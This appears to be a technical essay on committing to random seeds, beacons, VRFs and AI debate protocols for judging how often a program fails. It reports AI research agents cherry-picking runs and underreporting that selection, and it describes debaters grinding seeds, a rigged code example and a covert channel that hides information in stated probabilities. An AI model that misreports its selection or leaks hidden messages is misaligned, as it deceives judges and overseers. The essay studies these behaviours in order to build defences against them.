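| Agent Laboratory | Best in training | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory | Worst in training | 1% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Best in training | 82% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Worst in training | 0% | 49% |

Each percentage is based on 200 trials. The bias doesn't require any intent to deceive, because the language model saw the test scores when it chose. The candidates were complete experiments, not reruns with new seeds, but the same process would presumably favour a lucky seed.

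The selection was hard to detect from the finished papers alone. An AI auditor that saw only the paper caught 32% of the cases and wrongly flagged 25% of the clean ones, barely better than guessing. When it also had the logs and code, it caught 67% and wrongly flagged 27%.

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) summarises the closest case to a seed search, a 2026 case study called InnovationEval. The agents did many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best one for each dataset. They mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show that they were aware of it. Little of the claimed improvement remained without the selection that went beyond what the task's rules allowed.

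Alfaqeeh and colleagues also checked 256 numerical claims in 18 submissions by AI research agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run. Someone who only searched the files for each number would have accepted 87–95% of these misattributed results. To verify a score, a judge needs to know which run produced it.

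An agent's assurance that it was careful isn't enough either. In an experiment by Gunsilius and colleagues on data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search but still chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. On another dataset, about the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently chose the same analysis.

### From research reports to debates

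None of these studies measured a debate. The closest to one is a small demonstration in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, where Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two agents data from the same American health survey and opposite goals. One had to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood had fewer symptoms of depression, and the other had to find no link. Both succeeded using defensible methods. The agents chose between analyses, not seeds, and no judge had to decide between their conclusions.

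A careful judge could have noticed that the two results were compatible. The first agent estimated that scores on a depression scale fell by 0.045 points for each extra 10 nmol/L of vitamin D. The second agent's 95% interval ran from a fall of 0.050 to a rise of 0.060, so its analysis was too imprecise to rule out the effect that the first had found.

Searching over seeds is easier than searching over analyses, because the debater doesn't have to invent or defend anything. Trying ten thousand seeds on `pick` takes well under a minute. Training code is slower, but at Parameter Golf's limit of ten minutes per run, 50 seeds would take one eight-GPU machine a little over eight hours.

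The final report also looks the same whether the debater ran three seeds or three hundred. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about explanations of automated decisions, such as what a rejected borrower would have to change to get a loan. Someone who sees only the explanation can't reliably tell whether it is typical of what the method produces. Publishing the code and data may not help enough. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that this alone doesn't reveal how much results vary between seeds or what tuning went unreported.

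Unlike most readers of a research paper, an opposing debater has a strong reason to run the code on new seeds. This gives the judge some protection against cherry-picked seeds if both debaters have the code and enough computing time.

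## Fixing the seeds before the results are known

Searching over seeds misleads a judge because the debater chooses what to show after seeing the results. A seed commitment removes that choice by fixing the seeds, or the procedure that generates them, before anyone can know how the program will behave on them. There are several ways to do this, and each stops some kinds of cheating, but most leave at least one loophole.

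### A conventional seed

The simplest scheme is a convention, such as always testing on seed 0 or on seeds 0 to 99. It takes no extra work, anyone can repeat the test, and neither debater can switch to a more favorable seed after seeing the results.

However, everyone knows these seeds before the code exists. Suppose a program fails on 2% of runs. Its chance of passing on all of seeds 0 to 99 is 0.98^100, or about 13%. If its author keeps making harmless changes to the order in which it draws random numbers, about eight versions should be enough to find one that passes. A programmer who edits code until the tests pass may do this without meaning to cheat.

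An author who does mean to cheat can write code that treats the expected seeds differently:

```python
def pick(items, seed):
    rng = random.Random(seed)
    i = round(rng.random() * len(items))
    if 0 <= seed < 1000:
        i = min(i, len(items) - 1)
    return items[i]
```

This version of `pick` never crashes on seeds 0 to 999, but it crashes as often as before on all other seeds. A judge would probably notice the extra lines here, but might miss the same trick in a large program.

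### Seeds the judge draws after the freeze

The judge can prevent this by drawing the seeds late:

1. The debaters give the judge the final code and test, and the judge records a hash of them.
2. The judge draws seeds from the operating system's source of randomness.
3. The judge runs the test on those seeds, or has the debaters run it and checks some of the results.

A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns any file into a short string. Changing one character of the file gives an unrelated string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same string. Hashing the code again and comparing the result with the recorded hash therefore shows whether the code has changed.

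The order of the first two steps is essential. *A Reference for Randomness Beacons* (Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues, 2019), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes the same problem in factory inspections, where a dishonest manufacturer who can predict which items an inspector will sample can make those items properly and fake the rest. The seeds should also come from a very large range, such as all 64-bit numbers, so that no program can contain a list of the likely ones.

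This is enough for most code-review debates, because both sides already rely on the judge to be fair. Parameter Golf's organisers could have used it against golden seeds by assigning each entry its seeds after submission.

Having the judge fix the seeds in advance doesn't help anyone who distrusts the judge, because a judge who disliked the first result could draw again and record only the second set of seeds. Kelsey and colleagues warn that an auditor who secretly controls a sample can make it show too many or too few faults. One goal of NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* project is to protect honest auditors from being accused of this.

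The defender may also refuse to hand over secret code. In *Verification Across Intellectual Property Boundaries*, Chaki, Schallhart and Veith propose a sealed server that runs the customer's checks on the supplier's code and releases only the verdict. The supplier can confirm that the server chose its own random bits before it saw the code, so those bits can't leak it. But for checking tools that use randomness, Chaki and colleagues suggest adding the seeds to the source, which the supplier provides. In a debate, a supplier who also chose those seeds could search for ones on which the tool finds nothing, so someone else should choose them.

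### A published hash of a seed

A debater can also commit to a seed without revealing it, by joining it to a long random string and publishing the hash of the result. Later, the debater reveals both the seed and the string, and anyone can recompute the hash to check them. The random string is necessary because many programs accept only about four billion seeds, and an opponent could hash them all within minutes.

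The published hash prevents the debater from changing the seed later, but not from searching for a favorable seed before publishing. If a program fails on 0.1% of runs, a critic can expect to find a failing seed after about a thousand tries. The critic can then publish the seed's hash and later reveal the seed as if predicting the failure. A critic can also publish the hashes of a hundred seeds and reveal only one that fails.

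*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* discusses the same objection to preregistration, the practice of publishing a research plan before collecting data. The objection is that a researcher could try many analyses and register only the one that worked. The paper proposes requiring researchers to disclose their pilot tests, which makes lying riskier. That may deter people with reputations to protect, but it may work less well on an AI debater trained to win.

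A hash is more useful when it comes from the judge. If the judge publishes a hash of the seeds before receiving the code and reveals the seeds after the code is frozen, this prevents the judge from redrawing the seeds and the debaters from preparing for them. The remaining risk is that the judge leaks the seeds to one side.

### Rerolling

Another idea is to use the hash of the code as the seed. Then nobody has to draw one, and anyone can check it by hashing the code again.

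But the author controls the code. Adding a space to a comment changes the hash, and therefore the seed, without changing what the program does. The defender can run the test privately, edit the comment if the result is bad, and try again, which is called rerolling or grinding. If the hash determines a hundred seeds and the program fails on 2% of seeds, trying about eight versions of the comment should again be enough to find a set with no failures.

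Removing comments before hashing doesn't solve the problem, because the author can still get a new seed by renaming a variable or swapping two independent lines. The critic can also get a new seed by editing the test. The seed has to depend on something nobody knows when the code is frozen.

### Two numbers added together

The two debaters can produce such a number themselves, even if they trust nobody else:

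1. After the freeze, each debater chooses a random number from 0 to 2^256 − 1 and publishes a hash of it together with the debater's name.
2. When both hashes are public, each debater reveals its number, and the other checks it against the hash.
3. They add the numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 2^256. All the seeds for the test come from the result.

The total is random if either debater's number is random, whatever number the other has committed to, so each debater needs to trust only its own number. Mell, Kelsey and Shook (2017), in *Cryptocurrency Smart Contracts for Distributed Consensus of Public Randomness*, point out that without the hashes, whoever revealed a number last could choose it to produce any total. Including the names stops one debater from copying the other's hash, and later its number. Some debate protocols for randomised programs include a similar joint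 coin flip.

Contributors may not bother to choose random numbers. Chatterjee, Goharshady and Pourdamghani (2019), in *Probabilistic Smart Contracts*, note that many schemes pay contributors the same even if they submit 0 every time. Opposing debaters have more reason to choose randomly, since a debater who submits 0 gives up its own protection. But if both are copies of one model and both submit 0, the total is predictable. The judge can guard against this by adding a third committed number.

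The more serious weakness is the last-revealer problem. Suppose the critic has revealed its number and the defender hasn't. The defender can work out the total, run the test, and see who will win. If it would lose, it can claim that a crash destroyed its number and ask to start again. Mell and colleagues call this hitting the reset button. A debater with a 40% chance of winning each draw would have a 64% chance if it could reject one draw, and a 95% chance if it could reject five.

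Blockchain lotteries face the same problem, and their designers have tried several remedies:

- **Deposits.** In the classic scheme that Chatterjee and colleagues describe, a participant who doesn't reveal a valid number loses a deposit, and the lottery ignores the entry. The participant can still choose between the result with its number and the result without it, which may be worth more than the deposit.
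- **Time locks.** Mell and colleagues describe a puzzle that anyone can solve to recover the hidden number, but only after, say, an hour of computing. If everyone must reveal within five minutes, refusing only delays the result.
- **A later ingredient.** Ferreira, Zúquete and Bartolomeu (2026), in *Verifiable Randomness for Blockchain-Based Lottery Systems*, make revealing optional. If a participant doesn't reveal its number, the lottery uses its published hash instead. The lottery also mixes in the hash of a blockchain block that doesn't exist until the deadline, so the last participant can't tell whether revealing would help.

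A simpler remedy in a debate is to rule that a debater who won't reveal its number loses the dispute. Refusing then never helps, because the worst result the seeds can give is also a loss. This rule would punish an honest debater whose machine crashed, so each debater should keep a backup or use a time lock. A short deadline also helps if the program is slow, because a debater who can't finish the test in time won't know whether to refuse.

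### A public randomness beacon

A randomness beacon is a public service that publishes a new random number on a fixed schedule. NIST's prototype publishes 512 random bits every 60 seconds, with a time stamp and a digital signature. Each release, called a pulse, includes a hash of the one before, so the operator can't change earlier pulses unnoticed.

Mell and colleagues list three properties a beacon must have: nobody outside it can predict the next number, it never releases a number early, and it releases only one number for each time. The third prevents rerolling, because a debater who has named the 15:00 number can't ask for another.

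Kelsey and colleagues set out how to use a beacon for an audit that outsiders can check later:

1. Write a deterministic program that takes a seed and produces the sample.
2. Write a statement that names the beacon and the exact pulse, explains how to calculate the seed, and says what will happen to the results. It should also include hashes of the program and every other file, and say what to do if the pulse never appears.
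3. Publish a hash of the program and statement before the pulse.
4. When the pulse appears, combine it with that hash to get the seed, then run the program and report the results.

Neither debater can influence the seed, and there is no last revealer because the beacon publishes its number no matter which debater it favors. People who weren't present can check everything afterwards.

The most obvious way to cheat is to commit too late. The notes to *future drand*, a set of smart contracts built on the drand beacon, warn that everything that affects the outcome must be fixed before the beacon number, or pulse, exists. Otherwise someone can try different inputs until one gives a good result. A debater could also publish ten statements naming ten different pulses, then show the judge only the one with the best result. To prevent this, the judge should accept only one statement per dispute, before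 the pulse, and give a copy to the other side.

The beacon's operator could also cheat. Mell and colleagues note that NIST's operator can't directly set a pulse, because it is the output of a hash function, but could predict or influence it. The draft standard therefore has each beacon commit to its next random value in advance, so that users can safely combine several beacons and trust the result if even one of them is honest. The drand beacon instead spreads the work across many organisations, known as the League of Entropy. According to drand's *Verifying the `quicknet` beacons on Ethereum* (2025), its quicknet service has been running since 2023. Quicknet's numbers are safe unless enough of the operators collude.

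Blockchain hashes are a weaker source of public randomness. Mell and colleagues explain that a miner who finds a valid block with an unwelcome hash can discard it and try again. This costs the miner the block reward, so it makes sense only when the stakes are high, which is rare in code review.

### A verifiable random function

A verifiable random function, or VRF, lets one party produce random-looking numbers that others can check but not predict. *RFC 9381*, an internet specification by Goldberg, Reyzin and colleagues, describes it as a hash that needs a secret key. The key's owner calculates an output and a proof from an input. Anyone with the matching public key can use the proof to confirm that the output is correct.

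In a debate, the judge would hold the key:

1. The judge publishes the public key.
2. The debaters freeze the code and test.
3. The judge applies the VRF to the hash of the frozen files, and publishes the output and the proof. The output supplies the seeds.

The judge can prove only one output correct for each key and input, so it can't redraw the seeds. The debaters can't redraw the seeds on their own by changing a comment, because without the secret key they can't tell how the change would affect them. The debaters also don't need to trust an outside service.

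But the judge can calculate the output for any input as soon as the key exists. Yeoh, Rethinasamy and colleagues (2026) stress in *Verifiable Random Sampling* that a VRF fails if the key's owner colludes with whoever chooses the input. A judge who favoured the defender could tell it which comment to use. The defender could also reroll if the judge answered more than one request, so the judge should answer only one per dispute.

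The judge could also cheat when creating the key. In *On the (Un)biasability of Existing Verifiable Random Functions*, Carnemolla, Catalano and colleagues examined VRFs that do not rely on an idealised hash function. They found that almost all of them allow a dishonest owner to make a key whose outputs are predictable or otherwise biased. Hashing the output, as many practical VRFs do, removes the problem if the hash function behaves like a truly random one.

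*VeraSel* (Ma, Rochet and Elahi, 2023) uses VRFs to choose which computers will relay messages in a privacy network. To deal with dishonest keys, it requires every computer to publish its key before a public random number appears, so nobody can choose a key to suit that number. The VRF is then applied to the number.

A debate can do the same by feeding the VRF both the hash of the frozen files and a later beacon pulse. Neither the judge nor the beacon's operator could then predict the seeds alone. This is the strongest of these schemes, but the judge reveals last and could refuse to publish an unwelcome output. If the judge and debaters already trust the beacon, using it alone is simpler.

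### What the commitment must cover

Fixing the seeds doesn't help if a debater can change something else after seeing the results. The commitment should cover everything in this table:

| Item | What a debater could do if it were left open |
|---|---|
| Code version | Submit a version that behaves well on the chosen seeds |
| Test | Tighten or loosen the property after seeing which runs fail |
| Inputs, or the rule for drawing them | Switch to inputs that fail more or less often |
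| Environment (hardware, library versions, settings) | Rerun on different machines until the result changes |
| Number of runs | Add runs, or leave some out |
| Stopping rule | Stop at a favourable moment |
| Decision threshold | Argue afterwards about whether the count was high or low |
| Treatment of timeouts and invalid results | Exclude inconvenient runs as errors |
| Derivation of the seeds, with a fallback | Dispute which seeds to use if a beacon pulse is missing |

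If the program calls a language model over the internet, a seed may not control the model's answers. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* recommends recording the exact model version and the date of access, and keeping complete logs, because a provider can change a model without changing its name.

The same paper allows studies in stages, as long as the researcher writes down in advance what they will do after each possible result. Debaters could agree, for example, to run another thousand seeds if the count from the first thousand falls in a certain range. They would have to include both stages when calculating the chance of error.

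### Preregistering for a model that does not exist yet

Preregistration normally works because the researcher hasn't collected the data yet. With a seeded program, anyone can run the planned test before registering it, just as anyone can try a prompt on a released language model.

Researchers often use language models to label data, and they can adjust the prompt until the labels support the conclusion they want. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a safeguard. A researcher refines the method on current models, then registers it along with rules for which future models qualify. The final analysis uses the first qualifying model released after registration. That model serves the same purpose as a beacon pulse, because nobody can tune the analysis to it in advance.

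Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on 20 models, using 11 combinations of prompts and settings. In one task, models looked for AI-written text among peer reviews from 2020, which people had presumably written. In the other, models judged which of two consecutive days in a food diary had fewer calories, which should be the second day about half the time. A combination counted as a successful hack if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

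The next model failed to repeat the false result in 17 of 23 cases on the first task and 32 of 44 on the second. Thomas and colleagues also registered their own experiment in March 2026. Of the seven hacks that had worked on the last model before registration, six failed on the first qualifying model released afterwards.

The 53% threshold is low for a test with only 100 diary pairs. A fair coin tossed 100 times gives at least 53 heads about 31% of the time, so it isn't surprising that 12 of the 44 diary hacks, or 27%, carried over to the next model. Changing models seems to have removed most of the benefit of tuning the prompt, but with a threshold this low, some hacks would still pass by chance.

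Random seeds drawn after the freeze have two advantages over new models. First, they are independent of the seeds a debater has already tried, so the chance of error is the one the debaters calculated in advance. A new model, by contrast, may share its predecessors' biases. Second, seeds are available sooner. NIST's beacon publishes a new random number every minute, while a researcher would have waited an average of 14.5 days for the next qualifying model.

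Some economists argue that preregistration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* replies that cheap experiments make it easier to search for a good result and hide the search. Both points partly apply to code review. A judge who can easily test the program on new seeds can ignore whatever the debaters ran earlier, but the code, test and threshold still have to be settled before the new seeds are run.

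### A complete protocol for a 2% failure rate

Suppose a shop's website uses `pick` to choose one product to feature from each list of search results. The critic claims that `pick` crashes on at least 2% of searches, and the defender claims at most 0.5%. For a list of n items, `pick` crashes on 1 call in 2n, so the critic would be right if every list had 25 items and the defender if every list had 100. The protocol also works for programs whose failure rate nobody can calculate.

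1. **Define a run.** Each run takes one search at random from a file of last month's 50,000 searches and calls `pick` on its results with a new seed. A crash counts as a failure, and so does any run longer than ten seconds.
2. **Set the rule.** There will be exactly 1,000 runs. The critic wins if at least 11 fail, and otherwise the defender wins.
3. **Freeze everything.** At 14:00 the debaters give the judge a single package containing the code, the test, the search file, the software versions and these rules. The judge publishes its hash. The rules name NIST's 15:00 pulse, or the next one if that is missing.
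4. **Derive the inputs and seeds.** When the pulse appears, both sides use the function below to get the search and seed for each run, numbered 1 to 1,000.
5. **Check the result.** The critic runs all 1,000 and gives the judge the numbers of 11 failing runs, if there are that many. The judge replays those 11.

```python
import hashlib

def draw(package_hash, pulse, i, searches):
    z = hashlib.sha512(package_hash + pulse).digest()
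    d = hashlib.sha512(z + i.to_bytes(4, "big")).digest()
    position = int.from_bytes(d[:32], "big") % len(searches)
    seed = int.from_bytes(d[32:], "big")
    return searches[position], seed
```

The judge needs only 11 replays to check a test of 1,000 runs. Once the list of runs is fixed, "at least 11 of these fail" is an existence claim, and the critic can prove it by pointing to 11 failures. The critic can't gain by leaving out the passing runs, because the rule already allows up to 989 of them. If the critic can't find 11 failures, the defender wins without proving anything.

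The number of failures follows a binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each verdict:

| True failure rate | Chance that the critic wins | Chance that the defender wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.3% | 98.7% |
| 1% | 42% | 58% |
| 1.5% | 88% | 12% |
| 2% | 99.0% | 1.0% |

The critic wins wrongly 1.3% of the time if the defender's figure of 0.5% is right, and the defender wins wrongly 1.0% of the time if the critic's figure of 2% is right. Rates below 0.5% or above 2% make these errors even rarer. The threshold is 11 because that is the smallest number of failing seeds more likely at a failure rate of 2% than at 0.5%.

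If each run takes a lot of compute, the debaters could do 600 runs and require 7 failures. The chance of error would be 3.3% if the failure rate is 0.5% and 4.4% if it is 2%. They could also agree to take the runs in numerical order and stop as soon as the running likelihood ratio described earlier reaches a limit.

A win for the critic doesn't prove that the failure rate is at least 2%. A program that fails 1% of the time, which is between the two claims, gives the critic a win in 42% of tests. If the critic has to prove the 2% figure, the threshold must be much higher, such as 29 failures in 1,000 runs. A program that fails exactly 2% of the time would reach that threshold in only about 3% of tests, but one that fails 4% of the time would reach it in about 97%.

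The beacon pulse prevents anyone from editing the package repeatedly until it produces favorable seeds. If the seeds came from the package's hash alone, a defender whose program really failed 2% of the time would need to try only about a hundred versions of a comment to get winning seeds.

### When not to commit

A critic who claims only that a bug exists should be free to choose the seed without committing to it in advance, because a crash that the judge can replay proves the bug however the critic found the seed. The debaters still have to settle the code version and the property being tested beforehand.

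Requiring committed seeds would often hide real bugs. Suppose a bug causes a failure in one run in a million. A thousand committed seeds would have only a 0.1% chance of revealing it, while a critic who could search freely would have a 95% chance after about three million runs. Even one failure in a million may be too many if the bug corrupts a customer's records.

A critic with a mixed claim should first search for its input, then commit when it and the defender agree on how to measure that input's failure rate. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* recommends the same order for surprising findings, which researchers should label exploratory and then confirm in a separate registered study.

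The critic should also be able to report any other bug that appears during the committed test. If one of the 1,000 runs returns a product that isn't in the list, the critic can present it as a new existence claim, even though the agreed test counts only crashes and timeouts. If the defender changes the code to fix the fault, the freeze ends, and any claim about the repaired version's failure rate needs a new package and a later pulse.

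## Debate protocols for programs that use randomness

Drawing fresh seeds settles a dispute only if running the program again is practical. Some programs take days to run once, and others need a person's judgement partway through. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out how little of such a computation a judge has to check if two debaters have already carried out all of it. Their method, called doubly-efficient debate, requires an honest debater to do only a moderate amount of work beyond running the computation, and the judge should need to do far less.

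In a code-review debate, the computation would be a test that outputs 1 if the program fails and 0 if it passes. The critic claims the output is 1, and the defender disputes this.

### Checking one step of a run

If the seed is fixed, the critic writes down every step of the run, ending in the failure. If the record is false, at least one step doesn't follow from the steps before it. The defender points to that step, and the judge checks only that step.

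Suppose the critic claims that `pick(["a"], 123)` crashes. Its record correctly lists the generator's output as 0.0524, but then lists the rounded value as 1. The defender points to the rounding, and the judge can see that the answer should be 0. The same check works on a run of a billion steps, as long as the debaters can go through all of them.

A test that makes random choices has no single correct record. Each random step could come out either way, so a critic could write down whichever outcomes lead to a failure, in effect searching for a failing seed one step at a time. The defender could not point to a false step, because every outcome in the record was possible.

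### A joint coin flip at every step

To prevent this, the protocol makes the debaters produce the random outcomes together. The record is a string of bits, and the debaters add one bit at a time:

1. The critic states the probability q that the next bit is 1, given the bits so far.
2. Each debater asks a separate copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. The copies can't communicate.
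3. The debaters add the two numbers and drop any whole part, which mathematicians call addition modulo 1.
4. If the result is at most q, the next bit is 1. Otherwise it is 0.
5. The defender may stop the debate and dispute q.

For example, suppose the critic states a probability of 0.5 and the copies supply 0.83 and 0.41. The copies' numbers add up to 1.24, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.24. This is below 0.5, so the next bit is 1.

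If the defender never objects, the judge decides by the last bit of the record. If the defender objects, the judge repeats the disputed step many times, with the earlier bits held fixed, and counts how often it gives a 1. The defender wins if that frequency is too far from q; otherwise the critic wins. If the disputed step isn't random, the judge only has to run it once.

Neither debater can control the sum. If the defender's number is uniformly random, adding 0.41 or any other number to it modulo 1 gives another uniformly random number, as long as the added number doesn't depend on the defender's. The copies have to be separate to prevent this dependence. In the commitment scheme where two debaters add their numbers, published hashes prevent it. The critic also has to state q before it sees either number.

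Stopping the debate over an unfavorable outcome doesn't help the defender. The judge checks the stated probability, not the outcome, so a defender who objects to an accurate probability loses about 98% of the time.

The uncertain step can also be a human judgement. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system reviewing research on caffeine and learning must leave out studies with clear flaws. It excludes a study and says that three in four people would call it flawed. If its opponent objects, human raters look at only that study, and the system wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to three quarters.

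The coin flip is convenient but not essential. The researchers also wrote a version of the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and in that version the random numbers come from outside the debate. In a code-review debate, the judge or a public beacon could supply them. According to Reservoir's *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the Lean proof establishes correctness but measures time only by counting calls to the source of judgements. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, described the theorem as fairly simple and the paper as "just a baby step".

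### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem applies to tests that output 1 either more than 2/3 of the time or less than 1/3 of the time. It makes two promises:

- **Completeness.** If the test outputs 1 more than 2/3 of the time, an honest critic wins with probability at least 3/5, whatever the defender does.
- **Soundness.** If the test outputs 1 less than 1/3 of the time, an honest defender holds the critic to a probability of at most 2/5, whatever the critic does.

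These figures look weak because an honest debate with no objections amounts to a single random run. A test that outputs 1 two-thirds of the time outputs 0 in the other third, and then an honest critic loses. Errors in the stated probabilities and unlucky samples lower the honest side's chance of winning a little further. For an honest critic, the proof gives a chance of winning of (2/3 − 1/150) × (49/50)², or about 0.63, which the theorem rounds down to 3/5. For an honest defender, it gives a chance of losing of 1/3 + 1/150 + 1/25 + 1/50, which is exactly 2/5. Repeating the debate about 65 times and taking the majority result would raise the honest side's chance of winning to about 95%.

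The theorem also needs a condition on the test, because small errors can add up. Suppose a test outputs 1 only if 1,000 random steps all succeed, and each succeeds with probability 0.9986. The test outputs 1 about 25% of the time. If the critic claims 0.9996 for every step, the test would appear to output 1 about 67% of the time. Each claim is wrong by 0.001, which the judge can't detect without a very large sample.

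The Lipschitz condition limits this effect. A test is K-Lipschitz if changing the probabilities of its random steps by at most δ changes the probability of its final output by at most Kδ. In the example, an error of 0.001 moved the result by 0.42, so K is at least 420. A test with T steps can have a K roughly as large as T. When K is small, an error too slight for the judge to notice won't change the verdict.

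### Twenty million samples

The number of samples the judge needs depends on K. The protocol sets d = 150K, rounded up, and the judge rejects a stated probability if it differs from the observed frequency by 1/(4d) or more. For this, the judge draws

r = 192 d² log 100

samples of the disputed step, where log is the natural logarithm. With K = 1, d is 150, and r is 192 × 22,500 × 4.605, or about 19.9 million. Doubling K multiplies the sample by four.

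The honest debaters do even more work, because they must estimate the probability at every uncertain step. In the proof, they draw 192 d² log(100T) samples at each one. For a test with 1,000 such steps and K = 1, that is about 50 million samples per step, or 50 billion in all.

A computer could call `pick` 20 million times in minutes, but nobody could put one question to 20 million human raters. The constants depend partly on how the proof was done. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, would give the judge the same assurance with 3.3 million samples. The Lean version has different constants, and according to the paper, readers who are unsure should trust those.

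Even so, the theorem is impractical for an ordinary test. A judge who ran the whole test once and accepted its output would be right more than 2/3 of the time, which is better than the theorem's 3/5. With K = 1 and the paper's constants, the debate saves the judge work only if the test has more than about 20 million random steps. The theorem describes how the judge's work grows with the length of the test. If K stays fixed, the judge's sample stays the same size however long the test becomes. In general, the judge saves work on very long computations only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T.

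### Failing runs as witnesses

Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend their protocols to claims that depend on finding something, such as a solution to a hard problem. One debater first names what it has found, called a witness, and the debate is then about a test that takes the witness as input.

If the test involves no chance, the claim belongs to a class called NP, and the judge checks a single step. If the test is random, the claim belongs to MA, and the judge may have to sample. (In both cases the test may consult an oracle, a source of answers such as human judgement whose workings nobody can inspect.)

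The paper doesn't discuss bugs or failing seeds, so the table below is an interpretation of its theorems, not a result proved in the paper.

| Claim | Witness the critic names | What the test does | How the judge settles an objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence claim | An input and a seed | Runs the program on that input and seed | Checks one step (NP) |
| Mixed claim | An input | Runs the program on that input with fresh randomness | Samples one step (MA) |
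| Rate claim | None | Draws inputs at random and runs the program with fresh randomness | Samples one step |

A debater can include a seed found by searching in the witness for an existence claim, but not for a mixed claim, because the randomness in a mixed claim comes from coin flips made after the witness is chosen.

The witness theorems show only that a debater who already has a witness can defend it efficiently. They don't count the work of finding the witness, which fits the rule that a critic making an existence claim may search without limit.

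For a mixed claim, the debaters usually have to build a test that distinguishes between their two rates. Suppose the critic claims that `pick` crashes at least half the time on some list, and the defender says it crashes at most 10% of the time on every list. The test could run `pick` five times on the critic's list and output 1 if at least two runs crash. The test outputs 1 on 81% of attempts if the crash rate is 50% and on 8% if it is 10%, so the theorem applies.

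If each run counts as one random step, this test has a K of about 2, so under the theorem the judge would draw 80 million samples to settle a dispute that five runs could settle. The number of samples rises as the rates get closer together. The shop's test, with its 1,000 runs and threshold of 11 failures, has a K of about 90, so the judge would draw 160 billion samples. The judge needed 11 replays when a beacon fixed the seeds.

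The judge doesn't have to repeat a failing run to check an existence claim, which says that some seed makes the program fail. Even if the run takes a week, the judge can leave the defender to find a false step in the critic's record. This may be the most useful part of the theory for code review, although it requires a defender who can spend a week repeating the run.

### Later protocols

Doubly-efficient debate requires a debater to write out its whole argument in a form that people could check. For a large code change, that would mean explaining in detail why every piece of code works. An alternative is recursive debate, in which one debater splits its claim into smaller claims and its opponent picks one to pursue.

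Recursive debate has a weakness called the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose a debater falsely claims that a huge number is prime, and splits this into many smaller claims, each that the number has no factor in a particular range. A quick test can show both debaters that the number isn't prime, but neither can find a factor, so the opponent doesn't know which range to challenge.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) have the opponent estimate the probability that each smaller claim is true, instead of having to find the false one. The first debater earns a reward only by showing that an estimate is too high or too low. A reviewer who suspects a bug but can't locate it can therefore give low probabilities to the claims made by the code's author, who then has to answer with evidence, such as tests.

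The protocol draws random outcomes from these probabilities, using trusted randomness instead of the debaters' own numbers. It needs a stability condition similar to the Lipschitz one, so that small changes in the probabilities can't overturn the conclusion. An early version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which led to an error in the main theorem. A later version corrected it.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026), by some of the same researchers, presents a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem, in which the opponent picks a smaller claim at random. Suppose a debater says that two-thirds of the published papers on a question support its view, and that a majority is enough to prove it. If most of the papers go the other way, at least a quarter of those the debater counts as supporting its view don't support it. Picking one of those papers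 at random therefore exposes the false claim at least one time in four.

When the debate goes through several levels, these chances multiply. With five levels and a one-in-four chance at each, a single debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching the lie, so the judge needs thousands of debates to be confident. That can still be far less work than checking everything, and the paper proves that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do much better.

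Random picks are much less effective when every part of an argument has to be true. If a program is correct only when all 99 of its functions are correct, one faulty function makes the program incorrect, and a random pick finds it one time in 99. The protocol lets the opponent win outright against an argument that a single false part can defeat. In a code review, the critic should look for the faulty function instead of picking functions at random.

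*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives methods that need only one AI system and a judge, with no second debater. One of them works when the result would stay the same even if a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers were wrong. The judge can then spot-check a number of answers that grows roughly as 1/ε.

In all three papers, the oracle always returns the same answer to the same question. Their methods therefore suit disputes about a run with a fixed seed better than disputes about how often a program fails.

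Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, found that choosing at random what to read hardly reduces how much of a debate a judge must read. For a question that depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge must read at least 20 bits without random choices and at least 17 with them. The debaters in this model make no random choices, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues say it isn't clear how to define other randomised debates so that they would still be convincing and useful. For disputes about failure rates, the 2023 protocol remains the closest fit.

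### Accurate reports that carry a message

The judge in the 2023 protocol tolerates small errors in the stated probabilities, which leaves an otherwise honest debater some freedom. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows how a debater could use that freedom to pass on information unrelated to the verdict.

Suppose the debater knows the answer to some other yes-or-no question. The debater raises every probability it states by a small amount Δ if the answer is yes, and lowers them all by Δ if the answer is no. The record then contains slightly more or fewer 1s than it should, and a reader who sees enough of it can work out the answer.

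This hardly affects the debate as long as Δ is below 1/(16d). A debater that would have won 70% of the time still wins between 68.8% and 71.3% of the time. But with K = 1, Δ must be below 1/2,400, and the guaranteed amount of leaked information grows in proportion to Δ²T, so leaking most of a single yes-or-no answer would take millions of steps.

Holland and colleagues propose letting the opponent object to a shift that persists over many steps. Checking 100 steps together can reveal a shift about a tenth as large as checking one step can, but the judge then has to sample all 100.

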